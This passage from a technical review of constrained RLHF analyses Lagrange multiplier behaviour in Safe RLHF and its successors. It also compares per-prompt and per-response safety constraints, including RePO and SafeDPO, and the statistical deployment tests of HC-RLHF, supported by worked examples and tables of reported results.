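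The published curves of the multiplier and the moving average of cost, which cover about 300 steps of the first round, give more direct evidence about the constraint. Dai and colleagues describe the multiplier as shrinking once the model satisfies the limit, as it should under the rule. The plot's cost axis extends down to −6, so the average apparently fell well below the limit of 0. At a solution with a positive multiplier, the average would equal the limit. A lower average suggests that the run was stricter than necessary, possibly in part because λ declines slowly under the logarithmic rule.

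### Adaptive and fixed weights

To test whether adjusting λ matters, Dai and colleagues also trained models on r − νc with a fixed weight ν. They tried 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100, and had GPT-4 compare each model with Alpaca-7B. Weights of 0.5 and below favored helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness, and those of 5 and above did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 gave more balanced models, but Safe RLHF still did better.

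Duality theory makes this result puzzling. When every policy is allowed and the objective includes a KL penalty, the best policy for the fixed multiplier λ* also solves the constrained problem. Chittepu and colleagues use this fact to reduce the problem to a search for a single number, λ*. Under these conditions, fully trained models with adaptive weights could match a model trained with the best fixed weight but not beat it.

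One possible explanation is that the grid is too coarse. With the earlier illustrative values (a cost variance of 25 and β = 0.1), changing the weight by 0.01 moves the expected cost of the best unrestricted policy by 2.5 points. The useful range of weights could easily fall between 1 and 2, or between 2 and 5. Real models respond less sharply because a few hundred PPO steps won't bring a network to the best policy for its weight, but seven widely spaced weights are still a weak test.

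The KL penalty may also differ between the two methods. If the fixed-weight runs used the ordinary penalty with β = 0.1, the penalty at ν = 100 was a thousandth as strong as the cost term. In Safe RLHF at λ = 100, it is about a twentieth as strong as the cost term. The extreme fixed weights may have failed partly because the penalty was too weak to keep the model near its starting point.

Another explanation is that the path of training matters, since a finite run ends at a policy that depends on every multiplier value used along the way. A high multiplier early on could teach the model to refuse harmful requests, and a lower one later could let it become more helpful without unlearning the refusals. Duality theorems don't cover this effect because they compare optima.

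One could separate these explanations by training a new model with the same KL weight and with ν fixed at the value where the adaptive multiplier settled. If the new model matched Safe RLHF, the adaptive rule would only have saved the developer a search for that value. If it did worse, the way the multiplier changed during training would matter. Dai and colleagues report no such run. Saving the search would still be useful, although the developer has to choose a limit, a starting value and a step size instead.

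### Safe RLHF-V

*Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a later project by some of the same researchers, provides evidence that the path has an effect. The researchers extended the method to models that take images as well as text, training LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2-VL, each with about 7 billion parameters. They found that the model could collapse with the plain multiplier update.

Their remedy is a cap, which they call a budget bound. After each update, the algorithm moves λ back into the interval from 0 to a maximum value:

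λ_new = λ + α · (average cost − limit), restricted to the range from 0 to ν_max.

This rule also differs from the logarithmic one in the size of its steps, which no longer depend on λ. With α = 0.01 and a cost 1 point over the limit, λ takes 100 updates to go from 1 to 2, where the earlier rule would have run away. (An appendix to the paper still prints the logarithmic rule, which has no cap and can never bring λ to zero.)

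In the training curve that Ji and colleagues describe, λ rose quickly to the cap and stayed there while the model became safer. Then λ, the reward and the cost all oscillated, with the cost near the threshold. Finally, the reward and cost stabilized and λ fell to zero.

Other results in the same paper suggest that the constraint was needed, even though a final multiplier of zero would ordinarily mean that training for helpfulness alone would lead to a policy within the limit. Ji and colleagues also used PPO to train Qwen2-VL on helpfulness alone, and GPT-4o compared the trained model's responses with those of the original. On the VLSBench test set, the model trained only for helpfulness won 86% of the comparisons on helpfulness but only 44% on safety, while the Safe RLHF-V model won 85% and 61%. On MM-SafetyBench, the safety figures were 48% without the constraint and 78% with it.

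It is more likely that the high multiplier early in the run made the model safe, and that the model stayed safe after the penalty had gone. If so, the final multiplier is not the λ* of duality theory, and a developer who reused it as a fixed weight would get a much less safe model. GPT-4o's judgments are a different measure from the cost used in training, so the comparison does not prove this.

Ji and colleagues also varied the multiplier's starting value. When they kept the multiplier fixed, the win rates depended strongly on the value chosen, and extreme values produced gibberish. When they let it adapt, both win rates ended near 70% from every starting value. This is the best evidence so far for adapting the multiplier, and it fits the theory, in which the starting value shouldn't affect the solution.

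Ji and colleagues report neither the cap's value nor a run without it, so we can't tell how much of the stability is due to the cap. In theory, a cap is harmless if it is at least λ*, and a lower cap leaves the model over the limit. In the two-answer example with β = 1, where λ* is 0.5, a cap of 0.25 would leave an expected cost of 0.245 instead of 0.

### Oscillation and other remedies

Collapse is the most dramatic failure, but papers report oscillation more often. *RedRFT* (2025) fine-tunes language models to write attack prompts, with a constraint that keeps the prompts from turning into gibberish. It warns that a badly chosen learning rate makes the multiplier oscillate severely and destabilizes training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains more generally that the policy violates its constraints if λ reacts too slowly and becomes overly conservative if λ reacts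 too strongly.

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* reports the clearest measured effect of oscillation in a language model. In its 7-billion-parameter comparison, plain updates with deliberately large steps produced a less safe model than optimistic updates did.

Training runs are short, so the obvious remedy of a smaller step can leave λ too little time to adjust. Suppose a run lasts 300 steps and the cost stays 1 point over the limit throughout. Under the logarithmic rule with α = 0.001, λ rises only from 1 to about 1.4. Such a run is nearly the same as one with a fixed weight, and its result depends on the starting value of λ. *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning* (2024) reports that a poor starting value can cause extensive violations or stall training in simulated control tasks, and that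 no theory reliably predicts a good value.

Its solution is a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, a standard engineering device that Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel applied to multipliers in 2020. The ordinary update adds up past violations, so it corresponds to the integral part alone. The proportional part raises λ as soon as the cost exceeds the limit and removes the increase as soon as the cost comes down. The derivative part responds to how fast the cost is changing.

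Adding the proportional term is enough to stop the cycling in the bilinear example. Here λ is the accumulated term plus K times the current excess cost, and the step size is the same as before. With K = 0.1, the distance from the solution shrinks to roughly 8% of its initial value in 500 updates, instead of growing twelvefold. K must be above 0.05 here, so it has to be tuned, and *CSPO* describes the additional hyperparameters as a drawback of PID control.

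It is an open question whether PID control would help as much in constrained RLHF, because the experiments supporting it mostly use simulated control tasks. *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (2024) adds experiments on support vector machines, sparse networks and fairness constraints, but these too are very different from fine-tuning a language model.

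Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, get rid of the multiplier update altogether. They blame it for unstable training and replace it with a penalty of fixed weight that applies only when the average cost is over the limit:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − λ · max(E[c(x, y)] − limit, 0).

The penalty rectifies the average, not each response's cost, so very safe responses can still offset harmful ones.

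Duality explains why a fixed weight can work in this formula without a precise search, as long as it is large enough. If there is no duality gap, a policy's objective minus λ* times its excess cost is at most P. With a weight above λ*, any policy over the limit therefore scores less than P, while the best policy within the limit scores exactly P. In the two-answer example without a KL penalty, any weight above 0.5 makes p = 1/2 the unique best choice, which no weight does in the ordinary Lagrangian.

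Pandit and colleagues prove a different bound that does not rely on duality, so it also applies to neural networks. They claim that if rewards lie between −R and R, a weight of at least R/ε keeps the violation to at most ε. The constant should be 2R/ε, because the rewards of two policies can differ by 2R. With rewards between −10 and 10, keeping the violation to at most 1 point therefore requires a weight of 20. The result assumes that training finds the global optimum, and in practice they use a moderate weight without reference to R.

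In these experiments, human evaluators preferred the resulting model in about 60% of comparisons, on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The experiments also used a classifier trained on safety labels in place of the cost model, so this figure doesn't measure the effect of the penalty alone.

### Newer models and GRPO

Many recent projects replace PPO with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt and compares their scores instead of training a separate network to predict them. In their work on database queries, Chen and colleagues combined GRPO with multiplier updates, using one multiplier for each of their five constraints. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters on 5,000 examples, and describe the reward and all the constraint curves as converging.

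The larger model answered 85.2% of the questions in the Spider development set correctly. SQL-R1, a method with hand-designed rewards, reached 83.3% when Chen and colleagues reproduced it and 84.5% in its original report. On the harder BIRD set, the larger model scored 61.9%, between SQL-R1's reproduced 60.9% and reported 63.1%.

Adjusting the multiplier is easier in this task than in safety training. A program can check every constraint, and each score is either 0 or 1, so one batch can't move a multiplier very far. Learned harm scores, by contrast, vary by tens of points. *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (2026) derives a GRPO algorithm with multipliers for safety constraints, in which the policy's reward is the negative weighted constraint violation. But the accuracy gains it lists for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model come from two other variants with different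 objectives.

The August 2026 run in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* is a more direct successor to the 2023 experiment, using PPO and a capped multiplier. For each batch of prompts, it determines the multiplier, then takes a single PPO step. The model, Pythia-70m, has about a hundredth of Alpaca-7B's parameters, and all the paper's experiments ran on one consumer graphics card.

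These research experiments trained models with at most about 7 billion parameters, and they don't establish whether any company uses a Lagrangian safety constraint to train a model it deploys. IBM researchers took part in the work on database queries, but its constraints concern format and length, not harm. Dai and colleagues discuss one developer's model, Meta's Llama 2, as an example of the approach they wanted to replace, in which developers train separate models for different qualities and set the weights between them by hand.

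## Average, per-prompt and per-response constraints

Even a Safe RLHF run that converged perfectly would control only the average cost. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) shows the weakness with two prompts. A model answers one with a cost of −10 and the other with a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, which satisfies a limit of 0 even though the second response is unsafe. The paper calls this safety compensation, because the very safe response offsets the harmful one in the average.

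A developer can restrict compensation by applying the limit to smaller groups of responses. With a limit of 0, there are three levels.

| Constraint | Condition | Compensation it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Expected | The average cost over all prompts and responses is at most 0 | Between prompts, and between responses to the same prompt |
| Per-prompt | For every prompt, the average cost over the model's responses is at most 0 | Between responses to the same prompt |
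| Per-response | Every response the model can give has a cost of at most 0 | None |

The per-response constraint implies the per-prompt constraint, which in turn implies the expected one. The model in the example fails the per-prompt constraint on its second prompt. If it instead gave each prompt a response with cost −10 half the time and one with cost 5 the other half, it would meet the per-prompt constraint, but half of its responses would still be unsafe. Constraints can also limit a quantile of the costs or their whole distribution.

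In the two-answer example, the per-prompt constraint allows the harmful answer A with probability 1/2. A user who sends the prompt ten times then has a 99.9% chance of getting A at least once.

### How little an average says about a rate

Suppose, for illustration, that costs can't fall below −50 and that a response is unsafe if its cost is above zero. If just under 75% of responses have a cost slightly above zero and the rest have a cost of −50, the average is −12.5. More generally, if no cost is below −B and the average is −m, the share of unsafe responses can be anything up to 1 − m/B. With a floor of −50, a developer would need an average of −49.5 to guarantee from the average alone that at most 1% of responses are unsafe.

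Peng and colleagues measured the same average, −12.5, for Beaver-v1, the first Safe RLHF model. The cost model classified 9.4% of its responses as unsafe, far below the worst case of 75%. The developer could not have known this from the constraint alone, without counting the unsafe responses.

Compensation also affects training. Peng and colleagues chose sets of training prompts on which Alpaca-7B's average cost was above, near or below zero. On the below-zero set, the model already met the limit, but nearly half of its responses were unsafe. They fine-tuned it with Safe RLHF and with their own method, rectified policy optimization (RePO), repeating each run with five random seeds. When the model already met the limit, Safe RLHF did not make it any safer, and about a third of the responses in each batch were still unsafe at the end of training. With RePO, only a few of the 128 responses in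 a batch were unsafe.

Duality theory predicts the Safe RLHF result. When the average is below the limit, the multiplier falls toward zero, and training then optimizes almost only for helpfulness.

### One multiplier for each prompt

A per-prompt constraint needs a separate multiplier λ(x) for every prompt x. When every policy is allowed and the objective includes a KL penalty, the problem splits into one constrained problem per prompt. The earlier proof applies to each of them, so the duality gap is still zero, provided that for every prompt the reference model can produce some response with a cost below the limit.

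The multipliers can differ considerably. Take two equally likely prompts, each with the answers A (reward 1, cost 1) and B (reward 0, cost −1), and let β = 1. The reference model gives A with probability 0.5 on the first prompt and 0.8 on the second. The per-prompt constraint then requires multipliers of 0.5 and 1.19, and the model gives A with probability 0.5 on both prompts. An expected constraint uses a single multiplier of 0.85, and the model gives A with probability 1/3 on the first prompt and 2/3 on the second. The average cost is still 0, but the expected cost is lower than necessary on the first prompt and over the limit on the second.

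Pandit and colleagues object that Lagrangian methods would require developers to tune the multiplier for each prompt. The objection is fair for a per-prompt constraint, but an expected constraint needs only one multiplier.

A separate multiplier for each prompt could hardly be learned during training. Peng and colleagues, for example, removed duplicate prompts and trained for one epoch, so each prompt appeared once and its multiplier would have received only one update, based on very few responses.

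Under an expected constraint, a multiplier that works on a large sample of prompts should also work, on average, for new prompts from the same distribution. Per-prompt constraints give each prompt its own multiplier, so a new prompt has none. The trained network may still respond sensibly to new prompts, but the theorem no longer applies to them.

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) applies a similar structure to a different problem. Its constraints require the policy to favor the better response in each training comparison by a set margin, and each comparison has its own multiplier. Near the optimum, the multipliers act like an extra reward that applies only to responses appearing in those comparisons.

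With a frozen model, a developer could compute λ(x) when the prompt arrives by sampling responses, scoring them and searching for the multiplier that brings the reweighted average cost down to the limit. Chittepu and colleagues run this kind of search once, over a set of calibration prompts, to find a single multiplier. Repeating it for every prompt would require much more computation per answer. The developer could instead train a second network to predict λ(x), but this would add approximation error.

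### The rectified cost and Slater's condition

RePO aims at the strictest level. Its abstract describes constraints "imposed on every prompt", but the formula requires a cost of at most 0 for every response. To express this as a single average, Peng and colleagues use the rectified cost

c⁺(x, y) = max(c(x, y), 0).

A very safe response has a rectified cost of 0, the same as a barely safe one, so it can't offset a harmful response. The average E[c⁺(x, y)] is zero exactly when the policy never gives an unsafe response. Peng and colleagues then prove that the per-response problem is equivalent to

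maximize over π the minimum over λ ≥ 0 of E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) − λ · E[c⁺(x, y)].

The theorem doesn't use duality, because the minimization over λ comes after the choice of policy, and the problem in that order is always equivalent to the constrained problem.

The usual proof of strong duality fails here because it relies on Slater's condition, which would require a policy with E[c⁺(x, y)] below 0, and a rectified cost is never negative. The problem lies in the per-response constraint itself, which requires each unsafe response to have a probability of at most 0, and no probability can be lower than that. Even a policy that always refuses, with a cost far below zero, meets this constraint only with equality.

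Peng and colleagues conclude that strong duality is "very likely to fail". Slater's condition is sufficient for a zero gap but not necessary, however, and the two-answer example shows a milder failure. Let μ be the weight on the rectified cost, with β = 1 and a reference model that gives each answer with probability 1/2. The net score is 1 − μ for A and 0 for B, so the best policy gives A with probability

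1 / (1 + exp(μ − 1)),

and the dual function is log((1 + exp(1 − μ)) / 2).

| μ | Probability of A | Dual function |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 0.620 |
| 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 5 | 1.8% | −0.675 |
| 10 | 0.012% | −0.6930 |

The only policy that meets the constraint always gives B. It earns no reward and has a KL penalty of log 2, so the constrained value is −log 2 ≈ −0.6931. The dual function approaches this value as μ grows but never reaches it, and at every finite μ the resulting policy still gives A some probability. The same happens with any finite set of responses, as long as the reference model gives each prompt a safe response with positive probability.

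Neural networks normally give every token some probability, so no setting of the weights satisfies the per-response constraint, and there is no constrained optimum to compare the dual value with.

Allowing a small violation restores the standard theory. If the constraint is E[c⁺(x, y)] ≤ 0.01, refusal stays strictly below the limit, and the zero-gap proof applies with c⁺ in place of c. In the example, the best weight is then about 5.6. This constraint also limits serious harm, since at most 1% of responses can have a cost of 1 or more. To directly limit the share of responses that are unsafe to any degree, a developer can score each response as 1 if it is unsafe and 0 otherwise, much as Chen and colleagues score database queries. Both versions still average over prompts, so the model could concentrate its unsafe responses on a few prompts.

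### How RePO trains a model

RePO is a modified version of the Safe RLHF algorithm. Each step works as follows.

1. The model answers a batch of prompts, and the reward and cost models score the responses.
2. The algorithm splits the batch into safe responses, with a cost of at most 0, and unsafe ones.
3. For safe responses, the policy update considers only the reward. For unsafe ones, it maximizes the reward term minus λ times the cost term, divided by 1 + λ.
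4. The penalty weight rises by a step size times the batch's average rectified cost, up to a cap λ_max.

The split is necessary because PPO uses advantages, which are relative. A response can be less harmful than usual and still be unsafe, so rectifying the advantage would not identify the unsafe responses.

Since rectified costs are never negative, RePO's weight never decreases. Peng and colleagues stress that it is a growing penalty, not a Lagrange multiplier. Safe RLHF lowers its multiplier once the average cost is under the limit, whereas RePO's weight rises after every batch that contains an unsafe response, until it reaches the cap.

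For Alpaca-7B, RePO's weight started at 1, with a cap of 15 and a step size of 0.1. The untrained model's average cost on the test prompts was 6.24, and its average rectified cost must have been at least as high. At that level, the weight would reach the cap in at most 23 updates. It may take longer if the model becomes safer quickly, but once the weight reaches the cap, it stays fixed.

The cap breaks the equivalence theorem, which needs λ to be unbounded. A capped penalty still removes clearly unsafe responses but can let helpful, slightly unsafe ones through. With λ = 15 and β = 0.05, the value Peng and colleagues use, the exact optimum in the two-answer example gives the harmful answer A a probability of about 10⁻¹²², effectively zero. If A had a cost of only 0.05, its penalty would be 0.75, less than its reward of 1, and the optimal policy would prefer it to refusal by 148 to 1.

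Dividing by 1 + λ also weakens the penalty. The reward of a safe response keeps its full weight, while the cost of an unsafe one is weighted by λ / (1 + λ), which is always below 1. In the Alpaca run, Peng and colleagues also multiplied the reward term by 0.1, so cost counted 5 times as much as the reward of a safe response at λ = 1 and 9.4 times as much at λ = 15. The ratio could never exceed 10, so even without the cap, the algorithm as printed would not apply the unlimited penalty that the theorem requires.

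### RePO's results

Peng and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B and Llama3.2-3B with the cost and reward models from the Safe RLHF project, then used the same cost and reward models to score responses to the project's test prompts. They compared RePO with SACPO, which applies DPO first for helpfulness and then for safety. The safety rate in the table is the share of responses with a cost of at most 0.

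| Starting model | Training | Change in average reward | Average cost | Safety rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 6.24 | 43.99% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.58% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.72% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.08% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Example answers only | – | 7.51 | 41.59% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.74% |
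| Llama3.2-3B | SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.73% |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.46% |

On both models, RePO had the highest safety rate, and its average reward rose slightly while Safe RLHF's fell. The Alpaca results also show that a small difference in average cost can accompany a large difference in the rate of unsafe responses. RePO's average cost was only 1.35 points below Safe RLHF's, but 3.9% of its responses were unsafe, compared with 9.4% of Safe RLHF's.

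Both RePO models comfortably meet the expected constraint, but neither meets the per-response constraint that motivated the method. Almost 4% of the better model's responses were unsafe according to the cost model used in training. The exact optimum would give clearly unsafe responses almost no probability, so most of these responses probably result from imperfect training or have costs only slightly above zero.

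The comparison between RePO and Safe RLHF doesn't isolate the effect of rectification, although Peng and colleagues present it as a test of rectification alone. For Alpaca-7B, they compared their model with the published Beaver-v1, which Dai and colleagues had trained with their own settings. For Llama3.2-3B, Peng and colleagues trained both models with the same range for λ, but RePO's learning rate for the policy was 2.5 times as high as Safe RLHF's. The methods also differ in two ways, since RePO rectifies the cost and never lowers the weight. A run with an ordinary cost and a weight that can't decrease would help separate the two effects.

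GPT-4o, which judged mostly different prompts, rated fewer responses as safe than the cost model did, but it also gave RePO the highest safety rate for both starting models. Its preferences favored RePO less consistently. On 100 of the project's test prompts, it preferred the RePO and Safe RLHF versions of Llama3.2-3B equally often, at 42% each.

### Exact penalties in Certifiable Safe RLHF

Pandit and colleagues rectify the average cost, not the cost of each response, so their method, Certifiable Safe RLHF, constrains only the expected cost. They acknowledge this and argue that constraining every response would make training depend on the worst violation and become brittle.

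Rectifying the average has the theoretical advantage of allowing an exact penalty, which reproduces the constrained optimum with a finite weight. In the two-answer example, any weight above 0.5 works.

With a KL penalty, no finite weight can enforce a per-response constraint. The constraint requires the policy to give A a probability of 0, but the closer that probability is to 0, the more steeply the KL penalty falls as it rises, without limit. However large the weight, giving A a small enough positive probability therefore improves the objective compared with giving it none. Without the KL penalty, any weight above 1 would eliminate A.

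The word "certifiable" refers to a bound on the average cost at the global optimum of the penalized problem. The cost is a classifier's estimate, between 0 and 1, that a response is unsafe. Because no response can score below 0, low-scoring responses can offset high-scoring ones only to an extent that depends on the cost limit. With a limit of 0.05, at most 10% of responses can score 0.5 or more. With a limit of 0.5, the score that separates safe from unsafe responses in one of the paper's ablations, half the responses could score 1 if the other half scored 0.

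Training in that ablation also departed from the theory of exact penalties, in which every sufficiently large weight leads to the same optimum. When Pandit and colleagues adjusted the weight between 3 and 10, many responses to jailbreak prompts (prompts designed to get around safety training) remained unsafe. With a fixed weight of 30, all responses were safe, but many became much less helpful. One possible reason is that some batches exceed the limit by chance and trigger the penalty even when the true average is under the limit, and a larger weight makes these updates stronger.

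Pandit and colleagues also trained a model with each combination of cost model and objective. This experiment is better evidence for the penalty than the overall comparison with Safe RLHF, which changed the cost model too. The table gives the share of each model's responses that human evaluators judged safe.

| Cost model | Lagrangian objective | Rectified average |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF's | 64.0% | 70.3% |
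| New classifier | 75.3% | 93.6% |

The penalty raised the share by 6.3 points with the old cost model and by 18.3 points with the new one. The share of responses that were both safe and helpful rose from 59.2% to 63.0% with the old model and from 65.6% to 90.3% with the new one. Pandit and colleagues don't say how many prompts they used, so it is unclear how precise these figures are. The penalty may work better with the new model, a classifier, because a fixed weight is easier to choose for scores between 0 and 1 than for scores that vary by tens of points.

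The paper does contain a guarantee for individual responses, but it applies when the model is in use and not to training. The system generates N candidate responses, scores each one as

r(x, y) − λ · max(c(x, y) − limit, 0),

and returns the one with the highest score. Suppose that rewards lie between −R and R, and that at least one candidate is within the limit. If λ is at least 2R/ε, the chosen response exceeds the limit by at most ε. (Pandit and colleagues again state R/ε.) The proof compares N numbers and needs neither duality nor convergence. Discarding every candidate over the limit would give the same guarantee with ε = 0.

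This guarantee still depends on the classifier and on finding a safe candidate. If the model answers a difficult prompt safely 10% of the time, there is a 35% chance that all ten candidates are unsafe. In a test with 80 prompts and ten candidates each, a human expert judged 76 of the selected responses safe, compared with 49 for the Safe RLHF model.

### SafeDPO

A multiplier is unnecessary if training can exclude unsafe responses directly. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2025) attempt this in *SafeDPO* with a small change to DPO. SafeDPO starts from the per-response constraint that Dai and colleagues wrote down and then dropped. Chittepu and colleagues describe SafeDPO as a variant of Safe RLHF, but it does not impose Safe RLHF's expected constraint.

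The derivation sets the reward of every unsafe response to minus infinity. The Gibbs formula then gives

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x) for safe responses, and 0 for unsafe ones.

In the two-answer example, this policy always gives B, which is the limit that RePO's policy approaches as its penalty weight grows. The later conference paper by Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) also describes this policy as the limit of the solutions for finite penalties.

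The proof replaces Slater's condition with the assumption that the reference model gives safe responses a total probability of at least δ on every prompt. This is weaker than the assumption in the 2025 version, which required a single safe response with that probability. A policy that removes the unsafe responses and rescales the rest has a KL penalty of at most β · log(1/δ). If only one in a thousand of the reference model's responses is safe, this bound is 6.9β.

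Training uses pairs of responses. Annotators have recorded which response in each pair is more helpful and whether each one is safe. Kim and colleagues change the pairs as follows.

- If the more helpful response is safe, the pair stays as it is.
- If the more helpful response is unsafe and the other is safe, the two swap places, so that training favors the safe one.
- If both are unsafe, the algorithm discards the pair. (The 2025 version kept it in its original order.)

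Ordinary DPO on the new pairs needs no reward model, cost model or multiplier. On a pair with one safe and one unsafe response, its loss keeps falling as the safe response becomes more likely relative to the unsafe one. A network can therefore approach the minimum but cannot reach it at any finite parameter setting, just as no finite μ reached the constrained value in the example.

This also explains why an optional margin Δ, which asks for a larger difference between safe and unsafe responses, doesn't change the theoretical optimum, which is at an infinite difference with or without it. The margin does strengthen the gradient at finite differences. At a difference of 2, setting Δ = 5 makes the gradient about eight times as large. *BSO* (2026), which treats safety alignment as a problem of matching density ratios, calls the margin a heuristic because it does not follow from the constrained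 objective.

The loss is equivalent to the per-response problem when it is taken over the full distribution of response pairs and the policy can take any form. The actual training set has about 27,000 pairs. An unsafe response that resembles none of them has no label, so whether the model avoids it depends on how the network generalizes. SafeDPO's derivation therefore imposes the per-response constraint, but a trained model is not guaranteed to satisfy it.

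On the Safe RLHF data, slides by Kim, Kim and colleagues nevertheless report safety of nearly 100%, though with a more conservative model. The constraint itself doesn't require extra caution on harmless prompts, because the optimal policy is almost the same as for ordinary RLHF when all the likely responses are safe. An expected constraint with a positive multiplier, by contrast, keeps pushing the model toward lower costs even among safe responses. Unnecessary refusals by a SafeDPO model would therefore point to errors in the labels or in generalization.

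Later work still labels individual responses for safety. *Suan* (2026) presents SafeDPO's loss, which uses a binary safety label for each response, as a key development among methods that train directly on preferences. These labels identify which responses to exclude but not how harmful each one is, so the algorithm treats a mildly unsafe response the same as a dangerous one.

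## Statistical tests on held-out prompts and limits on the cost distribution

A developer can get a guarantee on the average cost without proving anything about training. The developer trains a model by any method, runs it on prompts not used in training, and deploys it only if its costs on those prompts are low enough. This test remains valid even if a duality gap or an oscillating multiplier makes the model worse.

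Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add such a test to Safe RLHF. Their method, HC-RLHF, follows the Seldonian framework, a 2019 design for learning algorithms that must meet a constraint with a stated probability. The developer chooses a cost limit τ and a failure probability δ, and the algorithm must satisfy

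P(the algorithm returns a model with E[c(x, y)] > τ) ≤ δ.

### How HC-RLHF works

1. The algorithm splits the prompts into a training part and a safety-test part.
2. It trains a candidate model on the training part, under a constraint stricter than the real one.
3. The candidate answers the n test prompts, the cost model scores the answers, and the algorithm computes an upper confidence bound on the expected cost.
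4. If the bound is at most τ, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

The last outcome counts as safe by definition. The developer may then go back to the base model, which the test has not covered.

The upper bound comes from Student's t-test:

U = average cost + t · s / √n,

where s is the standard deviation of the n costs and t is the 1 − δ quantile of Student's t distribution, about 1.28 for δ = 0.1 and a large n. The proof of the guarantee is short. The algorithm can return an unsafe model only if the true expected cost is above τ while U is at or below τ. The true cost then exceeds its own upper confidence bound, which happens with probability at most δ. (As printed, the algorithm compares the raw costs with zero, which is correct only for τ = 0. For a lower limit it must first subtract τ.)

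The probability δ applies to the whole procedure, not to the models that pass. If a training method produced only unsafe candidates, a test with δ = 0.1 would reject at least 90% of them, but every model that passed would still be unsafe.

The stricter constraint in the second step makes the candidate more likely to pass. It requires

average cost + K · (standard deviation of the cost) ≤ τ,

where K depends on δ, the batch size and the size of the test set. With the published settings, and taking the batch to be 128 responses, K is about 0.5. If the costs have a standard deviation of 10 points, training must bring the average 5 points below the limit, although a test on 4,000 prompts adds only 0.2 points. Most of this margin allows for noise in small batches and for repeated evaluation of the model on the training prompts.

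The standard deviation also limits how much a very safe response can help satisfy the constraint. With K = 0.5, if a response's cost is already more than two standard deviations below the average, lowering it further raises the left side of the constraint.

Strong duality no longer follows from the earlier proof, because the standard deviation isn't linear in the policy. With K = 0.5 and τ = 0, a policy whose cost is always 0 meets the constraint, and so does one whose cost is always −10. A policy that follows the second 10% of the time and the first otherwise has an average cost of −1 and a standard deviation of 3. The average plus K times the standard deviation is then 0.5, which exceeds τ, so the mixed policy violates the constraint. HC-RLHF still trains with a Lagrange multiplier. If this training works badly, the candidate is more likely to fail the test, but the guarantee still holds.

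### How many prompts a test needs

The t-test is exact only if the average of the costs follows a normal distribution. This is approximately true for large samples, but rare severe costs can make the approximation poor. Suppose 999 responses in 1,000 have a cost of −0.04 and the remaining one has a cost of 50. The expected cost is 0.01, just over a limit of 0. A sample of 1,000 responses contains no severe one 37% of the time. The measured standard deviation is then zero and the model passes, so the probability of wrongly passing it is at least 37% instead of the nominal 10%.

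Hoeffding's inequality, which Chittepu and colleagues offer as an alternative, avoids this problem by using the full range of possible costs. If all costs lie between a and b, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

expected cost ≤ average cost + (b − a) · √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

With a range of 60 points, 1,000 prompts and 95% confidence, the added margin is 60 × 0.0387, or about 2.3 points. For a yes-or-no safety label, whose range is 1, the same formula adds about 3.9 percentage points to the observed share of unsafe responses.

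When no response fails, a simpler calculation gives a much tighter bound than Hoeffding's inequality. If the true unsafe rate is p, the chance of seeing no unsafe response in n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls below 5% once p exceeds roughly ln(20)/n, which is about 3/n. So if 1,000 prompts produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 0.3%. With 10 failures in 1,000, the exact binomial bound is about 1.7%, compared with 4.9% from Hoeffding's inequality.

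The table gives the margins at 95% confidence. The t-test column assumes a standard deviation of 10 points.

| Prompts | Added to average cost, Hoeffding (points) | Added to average cost, t-test (points) | Added to unsafe share, Hoeffding (percentage points) | Bound on unsafe rate after no failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.3 | 1.7 | 12.2 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.52 | 3.9 | 0.30% |
| 4,000 | 1.2 | 0.26 | 1.9 | 0.075% |
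| 10,000 | 0.73 | 0.16 | 1.2 | 0.030% |
| 100,000 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.0030% |

Confirming that the average cost is a few points below the limit therefore takes few prompts, but confirming a very low rate of harm takes many. Bounding the rate at one in a million takes about 3 million prompts without a failure. The prompts also have to be independent. Ten responses to each of 100 prompts carry less information than one response to each of 1,000 prompts, because responses to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together.

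HC-RLHF applies the test to the average cost. A developer who cares about the rate of unsafe responses can run the same test on labels that mark each response as safe or unsafe.

### The HC-RLHF experiments

Chittepu and colleagues trained three models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. To measure how often the procedure fails, they ran it 30 times on the smallest, Qwen2-1.5B, with 1,000 resampled training examples, τ = 0 and δ = 0.1. All 30 candidates passed the safety test and were safe on a large held-out dataset.

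If the runs were independent, zero failures in 30 would bound the failure probability at 9.5%, just under the promised 10%. But because the test never rejected a candidate, the result would have been the same without it. The experiment is evidence that the stricter constraint produces models with costs comfortably below the limit. Checking the test itself would require candidates whose true cost is slightly above the limit.

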